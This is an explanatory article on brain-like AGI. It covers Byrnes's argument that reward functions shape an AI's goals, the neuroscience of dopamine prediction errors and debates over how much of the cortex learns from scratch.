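# Brain-like learning as a route to general AI, and what the brain's reward signals imply about AI motivation

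## Learning from reward, and the argument from the brain to AI

Brain-like artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would learn and reason by the same principles as the human brain. Interest in it comes from a similarity between research in neuroscience and computer science. Neuroscientists study how animals learn, within a single lifetime, from brain signals that mark some events as good and others as bad. Computer scientists write programs that learn from a number that measures their performance. Some researchers conclude that such a program, with the right design and enough computing power, could match human intelligence, and that its goals would depend on how its makers compute the number. Some people accept one of these claims and reject the other.

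### Reward, value and planning

When a hungry three-year-old tastes sweet mango for the first time, circuits deep in her brain produce a reward, which is a signal to a learning system of how good the present moment is. The rule that computes this signal is called the reward function. The child's reward function evolved, and it depends on the state of her body as well as the food, so mango produces a smaller reward after a large lunch. For an AI, programmers write the reward function. A chess program, for example, might receive 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

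Reward in this sense is an input to learning. It is neither the pleasure the child feels nor the goal she had, since she had never come across a mango before. Textbooks often treat reward and goal as the same thing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for instance, says the reward signal defines the goal of the agent (the usual word for whatever does the learning and acting). That is a fair description of what the programmer wants, but much of the dispute about AI motivation is about whether the trained system ends up with the same goal.

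By the fourth or fifth mango, the child brightens as soon as she sees one on the counter. She now has a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. She has also started reaching past the bread for the fruit. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto calls the rule an agent uses to select actions its "policy". In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward and improves its policy accordingly.

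"More reward" needs a definition, because rewards arrive at different times. The usual one, which Murphy (2024) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds up all future rewards and shrinks each according to how far off it lies:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and the total, G, is the return. The value of a situation is the average return an agent would get if it started there and followed its current policy. Suppose the child can have a biscuit today, worth 0.5, or wait three days for a mango, worth 1. With γ at 0.9 per day, the mango counts for 0.9³, about 0.73, so she does better to wait. With γ at 0.7, it counts for about 0.34, so she does better to take the biscuit. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

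By this formula, the return from today equals today's reward plus γ times the return from tomorrow. A learner can therefore correct its estimate of the return one step at a time, without waiting for all the later rewards. It bases each correction on the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward it receives or newly expects and the reward it expected before.

The child could get this far without understanding anything about mangoes. An agent that adjusts its values and habits only from the rewards that follow is model-free. Model-based RL adds a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions, and uses it to compare plans before acting. This matters when circumstances change. If the child's father moves the fruit bowl from the counter to a shelf, a purely model-free child keeps reaching for the counter until enough failures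 have lowered the value of doing so. A child with a world model who saw him move the bowl can reach for the shelf on the first try.

A world model also makes longer plans possible. At six, the same child knows that a market stall sells mangoes, that her grandmother shops there on Saturdays, and that her grandmother is more generous towards children who have tidied their rooms. She can imagine several courses of action, judge how good each outcome would be, and decide to tidy her room, even though tidying has never brought her a mango before.

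She learned most of what she knows about stalls and Saturdays without reward, by predicting what she would sense next and correcting her errors. This is called predictive learning, or self-supervised learning in machine learning. Her senses constantly show her whether her last guess was right. For example, she sees that a mango pushed off the table falls, and that the far side of the fruit looks like the near side. What she senses is enough to correct the guess, so nothing has to mark the outcome as good or bad. A system that learned only this way would have a picture of what happens but no ranking of what ought to happen.

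Developers first train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to predict human text, which is a form of predictive learning. They then adjust the models with feedback and reinforcement learning. Reward therefore also shapes LLMs, but only after they have learned from a great deal of human writing, whereas a child's reward signals operate from birth.

### What "brain-like" means

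Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, points out in *What's the problem*, the opening post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, that "general" does not mean "universal". Neither people nor any algorithm can find every pattern or solve every problem. An AGI facing a hard problem might solve it, build a tool that solves it, or find a way around it. People worked out how to reach the moon even though they have no instinct for space travel like the one birds have for building nests.

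Byrnes calls an AI "brain-like" if its code contains the same algorithmic ingredients that give people common sense and the ability to figure things out, whether engineers take those ingredients from neuroscience or discover them independently. The resemblance is in learning and cognition, which rules out several things the phrase tends to suggest.

Byrnes expects engineers to write the software for brain-like AGI much as they write machine-learning software today, without imitating evolution. Human-written code would set up the learning algorithms, roughly as the genome does, and experience would then fill in a very large trained model. Brain-like AGI does not mean whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a particular person's brain and simulate it. Nor does it require simulated spiking neurons or chips whose circuits imitate neurons. In an earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired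 AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes wrote that he saw no sign such "neuromorphic" hardware would matter for AGI. He also expects engineers to leave out whatever parts of the brain they can, since some highly intelligent people have no sense of smell from birth, and some people born without a cerebellum hold down jobs and live independently. He leaves aside whether such a system would be conscious.

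When Byrnes finished the original series, he summarized it for the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that brain-like AGI would differ from any known algorithm, but that its safety-relevant aspects would have much in common with an existing AI method, "actor-critic" model-based RL. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses what to do and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The child's policy corresponds to the actor, and the child's value function corresponds to the critic.

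Learning the way the brain does would not determine what an AGI wants, because the reward function is a separate part of the design. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes describes it as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they like. He uses "alignment" to mean making an AI's goals match the ones its designers intended, whatever those goals are. By this definition, an AI that wanted only to design a better solar cell would be aligned if its designers had intended that.

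### The argument in six premises

Byrnes published his series in early 2022 and revised it substantially in January 2026. Without the details of brain anatomy, his argument reduces to six premises.

1. People acquire most of their skill within a lifetime, by means of general learning algorithms. The genome sets up the algorithms and does not contain the knowledge of French or chess that they produce.
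2. Evolved reward signals decide what those algorithms are for. Byrnes, in the post *Two subsystems*, gives the deliberately simple example of a squirrel, whose brain rewards it for burying nuts, and a person, whose brain rewards high social status. The two learn very different things with broadly similar learning machinery.
3. Computers can run learning algorithms of the same kind.
4. Enlarged, and with enough experience to learn from, such algorithms would match or exceed human competence.
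5. The resulting AI's goals would come from its reward function and its experience.
6. The obvious reward functions, those that programmers would most readily write, would not produce concern for people.

If the first four premises hold, brain-like AGI is possible. They do not show that it will arrive before some other kind of AGI, although Byrnes puts the chance that sufficiently brain-like AGI will eventually appear at well above one half. The last two premises concern motivation, but they do not establish that the AI would be dangerous. Byrnes distinguishes "radically nonhuman" motives from dangerous ones. To conclude that an indifferent AI would be dangerous, he needs a further argument about instrumental goals, which are things an agent wants because they help it get something else.

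Byrnes defends the whole argument. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had equipped the brain with many specific training signals, accepts much of the neuroscience. In the magazine *Asterisk*, he credits Byrnes with a remarkable synthesis, in which a mostly hard-wired part of the brain trains a part that learns. He thinks modern AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have underexplored what signals should drive learning. Still, he calls the theory far from validated in its details and warns against overselling it as a route to aligning AI. He also concedes that Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety if LLMs can reach general intelligence without continual learning or an explicit world model, as many AI researchers believe they can.

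David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that maximising reward in a rich enough environment would produce general intelligence. Their position strongly supports premise 4 and does not depend on the anatomy of the brain. Sutton, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with Andrew Barto, is known for warning against hand-crafted designs. His "bitter lesson" of 2019, as Marblestone recounts it, is that simple general methods with massive computing power outperform hand-crafted detail, including detail taken from the brain.

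All six premises are disputed. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, oppose premise 1 because they think the mind contains specialised modules that evolved for particular tasks. Other researchers compare the cortex to a machine-learning system but hold that evolution has already "pretrained" it, so that it does useful things from the start. Byrnes counts both groups as opponents. A narrower objection concerns planning, which Byrnes likes to illustrate with the example of wanting a slice of cake and making a plan to order one. The forum post *social agency* suggests instead that he has learned from other people to associate thinking about food with ordering it, and that no general planning ability is involved. On that account, the six-year-old who tidies her room may only be doing what has worked for other children.

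Premise 2 divides people who otherwise agree. Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex in order to build AI, divides the brain into a learning part and an innate part, as Byrnes does. But as Byrnes reads him, Hawkins attributes hunger and greed to the innate part and nobler aims, such as understanding the universe, to the cortex. Byrnes thinks this is a mistake. He holds that all human motives, including curiosity and the sense of justice, come ultimately from innate reward signals.

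Some critics of premise 3 doubt that computation captures everything important in a brain. Kirkpatrick (2025) argues that the theory of computability neglects certain activities, including mathematicians' proofs of theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers, and functions of neurons that are more complex than those of transistors. Others worry that ordinary chips are the wrong material. Byrnes replies that neuroscientists simulate neurons on such chips all the time, and that an AGI could use far more power than a brain and still be worth running.

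The doubt about premise 4 is whether intelligence belongs to individual brains. People get things done with bodies, by trial and error, and in societies that pass on what they learn, so a bigger learning algorithm might gain less than its size suggests. Byrnes agrees that cooperation matters a great deal, but sees no reason why AGIs could not cooperate too, or why engineers could not give them virtual bodies, or real ones if necessary.

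The difficulty with premise 5 is that "its reward function and its experience" leaves open how much each contributes. Byrnes gives little weight to the early training that programmers control. He compares it to a childhood in which parents can shape behaviour at home, but the grown child moves to a distant city and settles into whatever habits suit life there. He argues that the character of an AI that kept learning after its release would likewise end up reflecting its reward function and the real world. Anyone who expects careful early training to settle an AI's goals has to reject that comparison or find a way to stop later learning from undoing it.

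Premise 6 looks weakest to people whose experience is with LLMs. Chatbots mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, which has persuaded many that the problem of getting an AI to do what people mean is solved, or nearly so. Byrnes replies that both the abilities and the good behaviour of LLMs come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. He thinks a system that learned mainly from reward would lack that source of good behaviour. Hawkins rejects the alarm for a different reason. He argues that a cortex by itself has no goals, so reverse-engineering one is safe. Byrnes agrees about the cortex but objects that nobody plans to build one by itself. A working AGI would also need a reward system, and its makers would have to decide what to reward.

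## Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Dopamine is the best-studied candidate for a signal that trains the rest of an animal's brain. It is a chemical that a small population of neurons deep in the brain releases over wide areas. One hypothesis is that a burst of dopamine signals a reward prediction error rather than the reward itself. A monkey that gets exactly the juice it expected has received a reward, but there is no prediction error.

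If the hypothesis is right, animal brains use a learning rule that programmers already run on computers. That would support premise 3 of Byrnes's argument. It would also provide a known mechanism by which evolved reward signals guide learning (premise 2).

### The learning rule

Sutton and Barto introduced the rule, temporal-difference learning, in the early 1980s, and took their inspiration from data on how animals learn. At each step the learner computes an error, δ (delta):

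δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward it has just received, V(current) is the value it had assigned to the situation it was in, V(next) is the value of the situation it has now reached, and γ is the discount factor. The first two terms together are a better-informed estimate of what the old situation was worth, because they include one step of actual experience. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

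V(current) ← V(current) + αδ

The fraction α (alpha) is the learning rate.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows it. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let the light's value start at 0. On the first trial the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the light's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial the learner expects 0.5, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75.

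An error also occurs when the light comes on. No juice has arrived yet, but the learner has moved from a situation with a value of 0 to one worth whatever reward it has learned to expect after the light. In this simplified example, the value before the light stays at 0 because no earlier cue predicts the light.

| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error when the light comes on | Error at the time of the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
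|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, juice given | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, juice given | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3, juice given | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4, juice withheld | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The reward is 1 on each of the first three trials, but the error at the juice shrinks and the error at the light grows. On the fourth trial the reward is 0, and the resulting negative error halves the light's value.

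### Recordings from monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this rule with about a decade of recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. The neurons are in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on.

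Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have come. That moment was more than a second after the light and no cue marked it, so the brain must have kept track of when to expect the juice as well as how much. In another experiment, juice that arrived half a second early or late made the neurons fire again, even though the monkey had fully learned to expect it.

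The burst, the shift and the dip match the pattern in the table. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways, and their responses were rather uniform. They fired for a morsel of apple much as they did for juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salty water in the mouth, which monkeys dislike, did not produce the same bursts. The uniformity made it plausible that the neurons were sending a single number to large parts of the brain.

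Schultz and colleagues already doubted that one number could be enough to produce realistic behaviour. An animal that didn't otherwise know which reward it had received might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They expected other brain structures to supply the signals about the type of reward. They also had to assume that the brain could represent the time since the light. Their model gave each moment after the light its own adjustable weight, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how neurons might do this.

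*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), a review of the field, calls the basic finding probably one of the most replicated in neuroscience. Researchers have seen the pattern in several species and in different tasks, using methods that measure dopamine release as well as neuron firing.

### Creating an error artificially

Recordings can show that dopamine neurons fire when an animal learns, but not that the firing causes the learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested whether it does by using blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s.

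If a rat has learned that a tone predicts sugar, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light, even though sugar follows it every time. According to the learning rule, this is because the tone already predicts a reward of 1, so the error when the sugar arrives is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light's value doesn't change. If dopamine carries the error, a burst of dopamine when the sugar arrives should make the rat learn about the light.

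The rats first spent 14 or 15 sessions learning that they could get sugar water from a port while a particular sound played. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. The researchers had implanted an optical fibre above the rats' dopamine neurons, which in two of the three groups carried a gene that made them respond to light. This technique, optogenetics, lets an experimenter switch on chosen neurons for a fraction of a second. One group received a one-second train of 20 light pulses through the fibre each time sugar arrived. Another received the same pulses between trials, when the dopamine signal could not act as an error about the sugar. The third received the pulses with the sugar but lacked the gene.

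A day later, the researchers showed all the rats the flashing light without sugar or stimulation. On the first trial, the rats whose dopamine neurons had fired with the sugar spent more time in the port than either other group (p = 0.005 and p < 0.001). Averaged over all three test trials, the difference among the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.055). One would expect the effect to fade over unrewarded trials, but this part of the evidence rests on few observations.

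The same team also tried to cancel negative errors. They trained rats to expect sugar after a sound, then gave them water instead, and later nothing. Normally rats soon stop visiting the port. Rats that received three seconds of stimulation when they expected sugar kept visiting more than the controls did, and some of the difference remained the next day without stimulation. Their visits still fell below the earlier rate, perhaps because the stimulation was too weak to cancel the dip completely, or because other circuits also suppress behaviour that is no longer rewarded.

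Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation made the sugar more rewarding, which would have produced a real prediction error. They paired stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water that the rats liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer the paired flavour. This favours the view that the stimulation imitated a prediction error without changing the reward.

Later experiments support the same conclusion. Dudhabhate and Costa cite work in which briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative error. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys received juice with optogenetic stimulation after one picture and juice alone after another. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the picture that led to stimulation.

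The burst at the cue is harder to interpret because, in the table, the error when the light comes on always equals the light's value. A recording at that moment therefore can't show which of the two the burst represents. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* addressed this in mice by changing dopamine activity at different times. Learning depended on the dopamine signal after the outcome, which carried the prediction error, and not on the earlier signal, which carried the predicted value.

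### Learning without reward

There are two possible explanations for why the rats in the blocking experiment went to the port when they saw the light. The light may have gained value, as the learning rule implies. Or the rats may have learned that sugar follows the light, and gone to the port because they wanted sugar. Stimulating dopamine neurons could have caused either kind of learning.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments designed to separate these possibilities. The researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons while the animals learned which events went together, sometimes with reward and sometimes without. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, including other cues that were worth nothing to them, but the cues did not gain value in any of the experiments. The artificial bursts of dopamine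 caused learning that looked more like building a world model than updating a value.

In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the cue after the reward instead of before it. Animals trained this way connect the cue with the reward and also learn that it signals a time without reward. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons at the change from reward to cue, both associations disappeared. They concluded that dopamine errors serve as a general teaching signal.

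These experiments show what dopamine can do when an experimenter controls it. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) measured its natural release while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another, before either was linked to reward. In that phase both r and V are 0, so the temporal-difference error should be 0. But dopamine release still tracked the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues. Once the task included reward, dopamine release in the same regions also tracked errors in predicting reward.

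This blurs the distinction between predictive learning and reinforcement learning. A computer program can give each its own error signal, but in the brain, dopamine may help with both. The experiments still support the idea that the brain learns from prediction errors, though they are evidence against the claim that every dopamine error is about reward.

### More than one number

Even where dopamine follows reward, different neurons may signal different prediction errors. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons use a distributional code, an idea from machine learning in which a system learns the range of likely rewards rather than just the average.

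The learner needs only one change to the rule, which is to let some units learn faster from good surprises and others from bad ones. Suppose a cue leads to juice worth 1 half the time and to nothing otherwise. A unit that learns equally from both kinds of surprise settles at a prediction of 0.5. An optimistic unit, which learns three times as fast from good surprises, settles at 0.75, because it takes three bad surprises to undo one good one of the same size. A pessimistic unit, with the opposite bias, settles at 0.25. If the animal now receives juice worth 0.5, the first unit has no error, the optimistic one has an error of −0.25, and the pessimistic one has an error of +0.25. Together, the three errors from this one reward carry information about how risky the cue is.

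*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* states that this model explains dopamine responses in rodents better than the classic one. It also reports similar evidence from single neurons in monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Neurons that made more optimistic predictions also responded more strongly to positive errors, and neurons differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. Distributional coding refines the original hypothesis. The errors all still concern reward, but a single number cannot represent them.

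Other dopamine neurons do not seem to deal with reward at all. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied mice that heard a burst of tones and had to choose the left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. The striatum, which lies beneath the cortex and receives much of the brain's dopamine, helps select actions. The researchers measured dopamine in its lower front part (the ventral striatum) in seven mice and in its rear end (the tail of the striatum) in ten.

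Dopamine in the ventral striatum rose with reward and dipped without it, as the classic hypothesis predicts. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. It hardly changed with the outcome, and making the reward larger or smaller than usual had no significant effect. Movement alone does not explain this response, because it shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the mice made the same movement.

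Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal in the tail as an action prediction error, the difference between what an animal does and what it was likely to do in that situation. If a mouse has a 50 per cent tendency to turn left at a certain sound and does so, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once practice has raised the tendency to 90 per cent, the error is only 0.1. The calculation does not include reward. Learning from such errors makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever it did before. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail gave mice this kind of bias, but the same stimulation in the ventral striatum did not.

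A rule that strengthens whatever an animal has just done would, on its own, strengthen mistakes too. In the researchers' model, reward prediction errors first steer the mouse towards the correct port, and action prediction errors then turn that response into a stable habit. The habit system matters for learning in practice. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum in nine mice, those mice learned more slowly than five controls and never became as accurate.

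Dudhabhate and Costa describe how midbrain dopamine neurons that send their fibres to different places differ in the genes they use and in when they fire. The firing of many of these neurons does not look like a reward prediction error. The classic prediction-error pattern is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, especially to the nucleus accumbens. Even among the kind of dopamine neurons that shows this pattern, some seem to follow details of an animal's movements, and some respond when one reward replaces another of similar value.

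The fruit fly offers the clearest anatomical example of separate dopamine signals. Anatomists distinguish roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in its mushroom body, the part of the insect brain that learns which smells to approach or avoid. Each kind supplies its own small compartments, so the fly can change one set of connections without changing the others. Flies are only distantly related to mammals, so their wiring cannot settle how a mammal's brain works, but it does show that evolution can produce many separate dopamine signals even in a very small brain.

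### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, objects to a different part of this account. He distinguishes "liking", the pleasure of having something, from "wanting", the motivation to pursue it. The two usually occur together, but he argues that they depend on different brain systems and that dopamine is responsible for wanting.

Berridge's best-known evidence comes from rats' facial reactions to taste. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In work that he and Terry Robinson reviewed in 1998, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum would not feed themselves and would have starved without help. But when experimenters put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. This suggests that they still enjoyed the taste of food even though they had lost the drive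 to seek it.

This counts strongly against treating dopamine as pleasure, but the prediction-error hypothesis doesn't depend on that view. The dispute is over whether dopamine changes what an animal learns or how strongly it acts on what it has already learned. Berridge calls the effect of dopamine on a cue "incentive salience", meaning that the cue itself becomes attractive and hard to ignore. On this view, a burst of dopamine when the light comes on makes the monkey reach for the lever immediately, whereas on the prediction-error view the burst mainly corrects a value that the monkey will use next time.

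When an animal's needs suddenly change, its motivation can change without new learning. Under the simple learning rule, a stored value changes only after a new experience. But rats that become short of salt for the first time immediately pursue a cue for a salty solution they had previously found disgusting. Dudhabhate and Costa note that an animal's dopamine response to a particular reward also falls immediately when the animal has lost its appetite for that reward. The brain must therefore combine what it has learned with the present state of the body, either through the kind of motivational boost that Berridge describes or through a world model that recalculates the cue's value.

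Researchers have a similar disagreement about "ramps". In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Under the simplest learning rule, there should be no prediction error during this approach, and the rise looks more like growing motivation. But the rule can produce a ramp if the animal's estimate of value climbs more and more steeply as the goal gets closer. For example, if the values at successive steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and γ is 1, the errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

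Dopamine may both teach and motivate. *Putting desire on a budget* proposes a model in which it affects both how animals learn values and how strongly they act on them. Steinberg and colleagues, whose experiment is the standard evidence for the teaching role, also allowed that dopamine released at a cue might make the cue attractive in its own right. They stimulated dopamine neurons when rats received a reward and tested the rats a day later, which shows that dopamine can teach but doesn't rule out other roles.

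### Looking backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct challenge to the prediction-error hypothesis. In temporal-difference learning, an animal that sees a light predicts how much reward will follow. Jeong and colleagues propose that the animal instead does the important calculation when the reward arrives, searching its memory for events that preceded the reward more often than chance would explain. Because rewards are much rarer than possible cues, this could take much less computation than making predictions from every cue.

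Suppose a light comes on 10 times and a drop of juice follows each time, but another 10 drops arrive with no light. The forward probability, that juice follows the light, is 1. Only 10 of the 20 drops came after a light, so the backward probability, that a light preceded the juice, is 0.5. An animal that stores the backward probability can still predict juice by using Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability, to calculate the forward one: 0.5 × 20 ÷ 10 = 1. In the researchers' theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes. They call the quantity involved ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

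The theory reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking. Jeong and colleagues therefore devised 11 tests for which the two accounts predict different results. They measured dopamine in the mouse nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for reward prediction errors is strongest.

In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest at first, when the sugar is a complete surprise, and then fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Under ANCCR, the dopamine response should grow, and it did in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that the growth did not come from their discovering how good sugar was. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, as ANCCR also predicts. The growth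 in the response is strong evidence against the usual version of temporal-difference learning, in which no prediction error should exceed the error for a completely unexpected reward.

The dopamine response to a sound that predicted sugar developed well before the mice began to lick in anticipation. It also persisted after the sugar stopped coming and the mice gave up licking. If dopamine directly trained the value that drives licking, the dopamine response and the licking should have changed at closer to the same time.

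Some of the other tests are less damaging. When the researchers lengthened the delay between sound and sugar from 3 to 9 seconds, the response to the sound hardly changed, although discounting should have reduced it. But the size of the expected reduction depends on γ, and at 0.99 per second the sound's value would drop only from 0.97 to 0.91. In another test, a second cue sometimes came on while the mouse was still waiting for the sugar that the first had promised. The standard model predicts a negative error at that moment, but the mice's dopamine rose. That result refutes models that can track only one cue at a time, but not every model that learns from reward prediction errors.

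Defenders of forward prediction have replied with experiments. Qian and colleagues taught animals that a cue predicted reward, then weakened the connection by adding rewards that came either without warning or after a second cue. Either way, a smaller share of all rewards now followed the original cue, so the backward calculation gives the same answer in both cases. But the unannounced rewards weakened the dopamine response to the original cue more. Forward prediction can explain this, because unannounced rewards raise the value of being in the experimental chamber, so the original cue brings less of an improvement.

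*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a January 2026 paper defending ANCCR, calls that conclusion premature. It argues that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as alike. A reward after the second cue would then partly confirm the first cue's association with the reward, and only unannounced rewards would weaken both associations. The explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the theory that experimenters would have to test separately.

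A month later, the defenders of backward learning published *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, which reports that the amount an animal learns from each reward increases in proportion to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, the animal learns about ten times more from each, so the total time it needs stays the same. The pattern held while the number of rewards varied by a factor of 20. In the rule at the beginning of this section, α is a constant that the programmer picks. The programmer could make it depend on the time between rewards, but the standard theory gives no reason to, whereas the proportional increase follows directly from the backward calculation.

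In May 2026, Dudhabhate and Costa wrote that the field is probably moving towards a new theory, and that researchers will either improve the temporal-difference account substantially or abandon it. Costa also co-authored the experiment on neutral cues, so he has a stake in the question. But even the rival theories keep the idea that brains learn by comparing what happens with some baseline, whether that is an expected reward, an expected cue, a habitual action or the rate at which two events coincide by chance. There is strong evidence that something like prediction-error learning happens in the brain, but no evidence that one number trains the whole brain. That fits Marblestone's proposal of many specific training signals better than it fits a reinforcement-learning program with a single reward. None of these experiments explains why a monkey finds juice rewarding, and the formula takes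 the reward, r, as given.

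## How much of human ability is learned within a lifetime

Learning rules such as temporal-difference learning adjust existing connections, so what an animal can do depends partly on the state of those connections when learning begins. Premise 1 of Byrnes's argument is that people acquire most of their skill through general learning algorithms. People agree that children learn French or chess, but disagree about what the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain used for language, planning and detailed vision, can do before it has learned anything.

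### What "learning from scratch" means

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its first outputs are no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. A new flash drive also fits this definition, because it holds nothing useful until someone saves a file. So does an artificial neural network whose weights (the strengths of its connections) start out random.

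A lot can still be innate, including the rules by which neurons change their connections, the large-scale wiring between regions, and the ages at which each region learns fastest. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would fit his definition, though he doesn't think the cortex is like that. The definition excludes only circuits that do something useful before they have learned to.

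An animal can also learn from scratch without learning about the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird with an innate ability to judge whether a song is good but no innate instructions for singing one. The bird could find a good song by trial and error, and every bird of its species might end up with much the same song. People would call the song instinctive, although each bird had learned it from scratch.

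Evidence that the brain is plastic does not show that it learns from scratch, because neuroscientists use "plasticity" for any lasting change in the brain. In mice, for example, a circuit in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, makes an animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. That is plasticity, but the circuit works like a counter, tracking one quantity for one purpose. A bigger learning network can usually learn more, whereas it is hard to say what a bigger counter would be.

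Byrnes hypothesizes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, all learn from scratch, apart from possible minor exceptions. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth, and he calls them the Steering Subsystem because they send rewards and other teaching signals to the rest of the brain. The 90 per cent figure measures brain volume, so it doesn't imply that people learn 90 per cent of their abilities.

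### Rival accounts of the newborn cortex

Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, has also endorsed the view that the cortex learns from scratch. Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker instead propose evolved modules for tasks such as recognising faces or acquiring grammar. Byrnes groups the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum with them, because Tenenbaum's school also explains human thought through rich innate structure.

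Supporters of "evolutionary pretraining" think the cortex learns like an artificial network but does not start with random weights. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes a similar model, in which evolution is an outer loop that selects genomes and learning is an inner loop that adjusts the circuits those genomes build. It argues that evolution should often favour as much innate ability as possible, since an animal that can cope at birth is more likely to survive.

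All three accounts allow for a great deal of learning, so evidence that adults have learned something rarely favours one over another. The accounts differ on whether the cortex does anything useful in the first hours of life.

### What fits in a genome

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. In Zador's view, animals learn much faster than artificial networks because they start life with highly structured brain connections.

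The genome is far too small to list those connections one by one. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. A list would have to identify, for each synapse, at least the neuron at the far end, and picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits:

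100 trillion × 37 bits = 3,700 trillion bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times the size of the genome. Even storing a single bit per synapse would take 16,000 genomes. *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023) uses a higher figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron, which gives about 600 trillion synapses and a list more than three million times too long to fit in the genome. The genome also has to hold the instructions for building the rest of the body, including the liver and the skin.

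However, a genome can hold wiring rules. If the brain had 5,000 types of neuron, a table of how readily each type connects to each of the others would have 25 million entries. At one byte per entry, it would take up 25 megabytes, about 3 per cent of the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes brain development as the unpacking of a compressed set of rules. For example, growing nerve fibres can find their targets by following chemical cues. Zador calls the compression a "genomic bottleneck".

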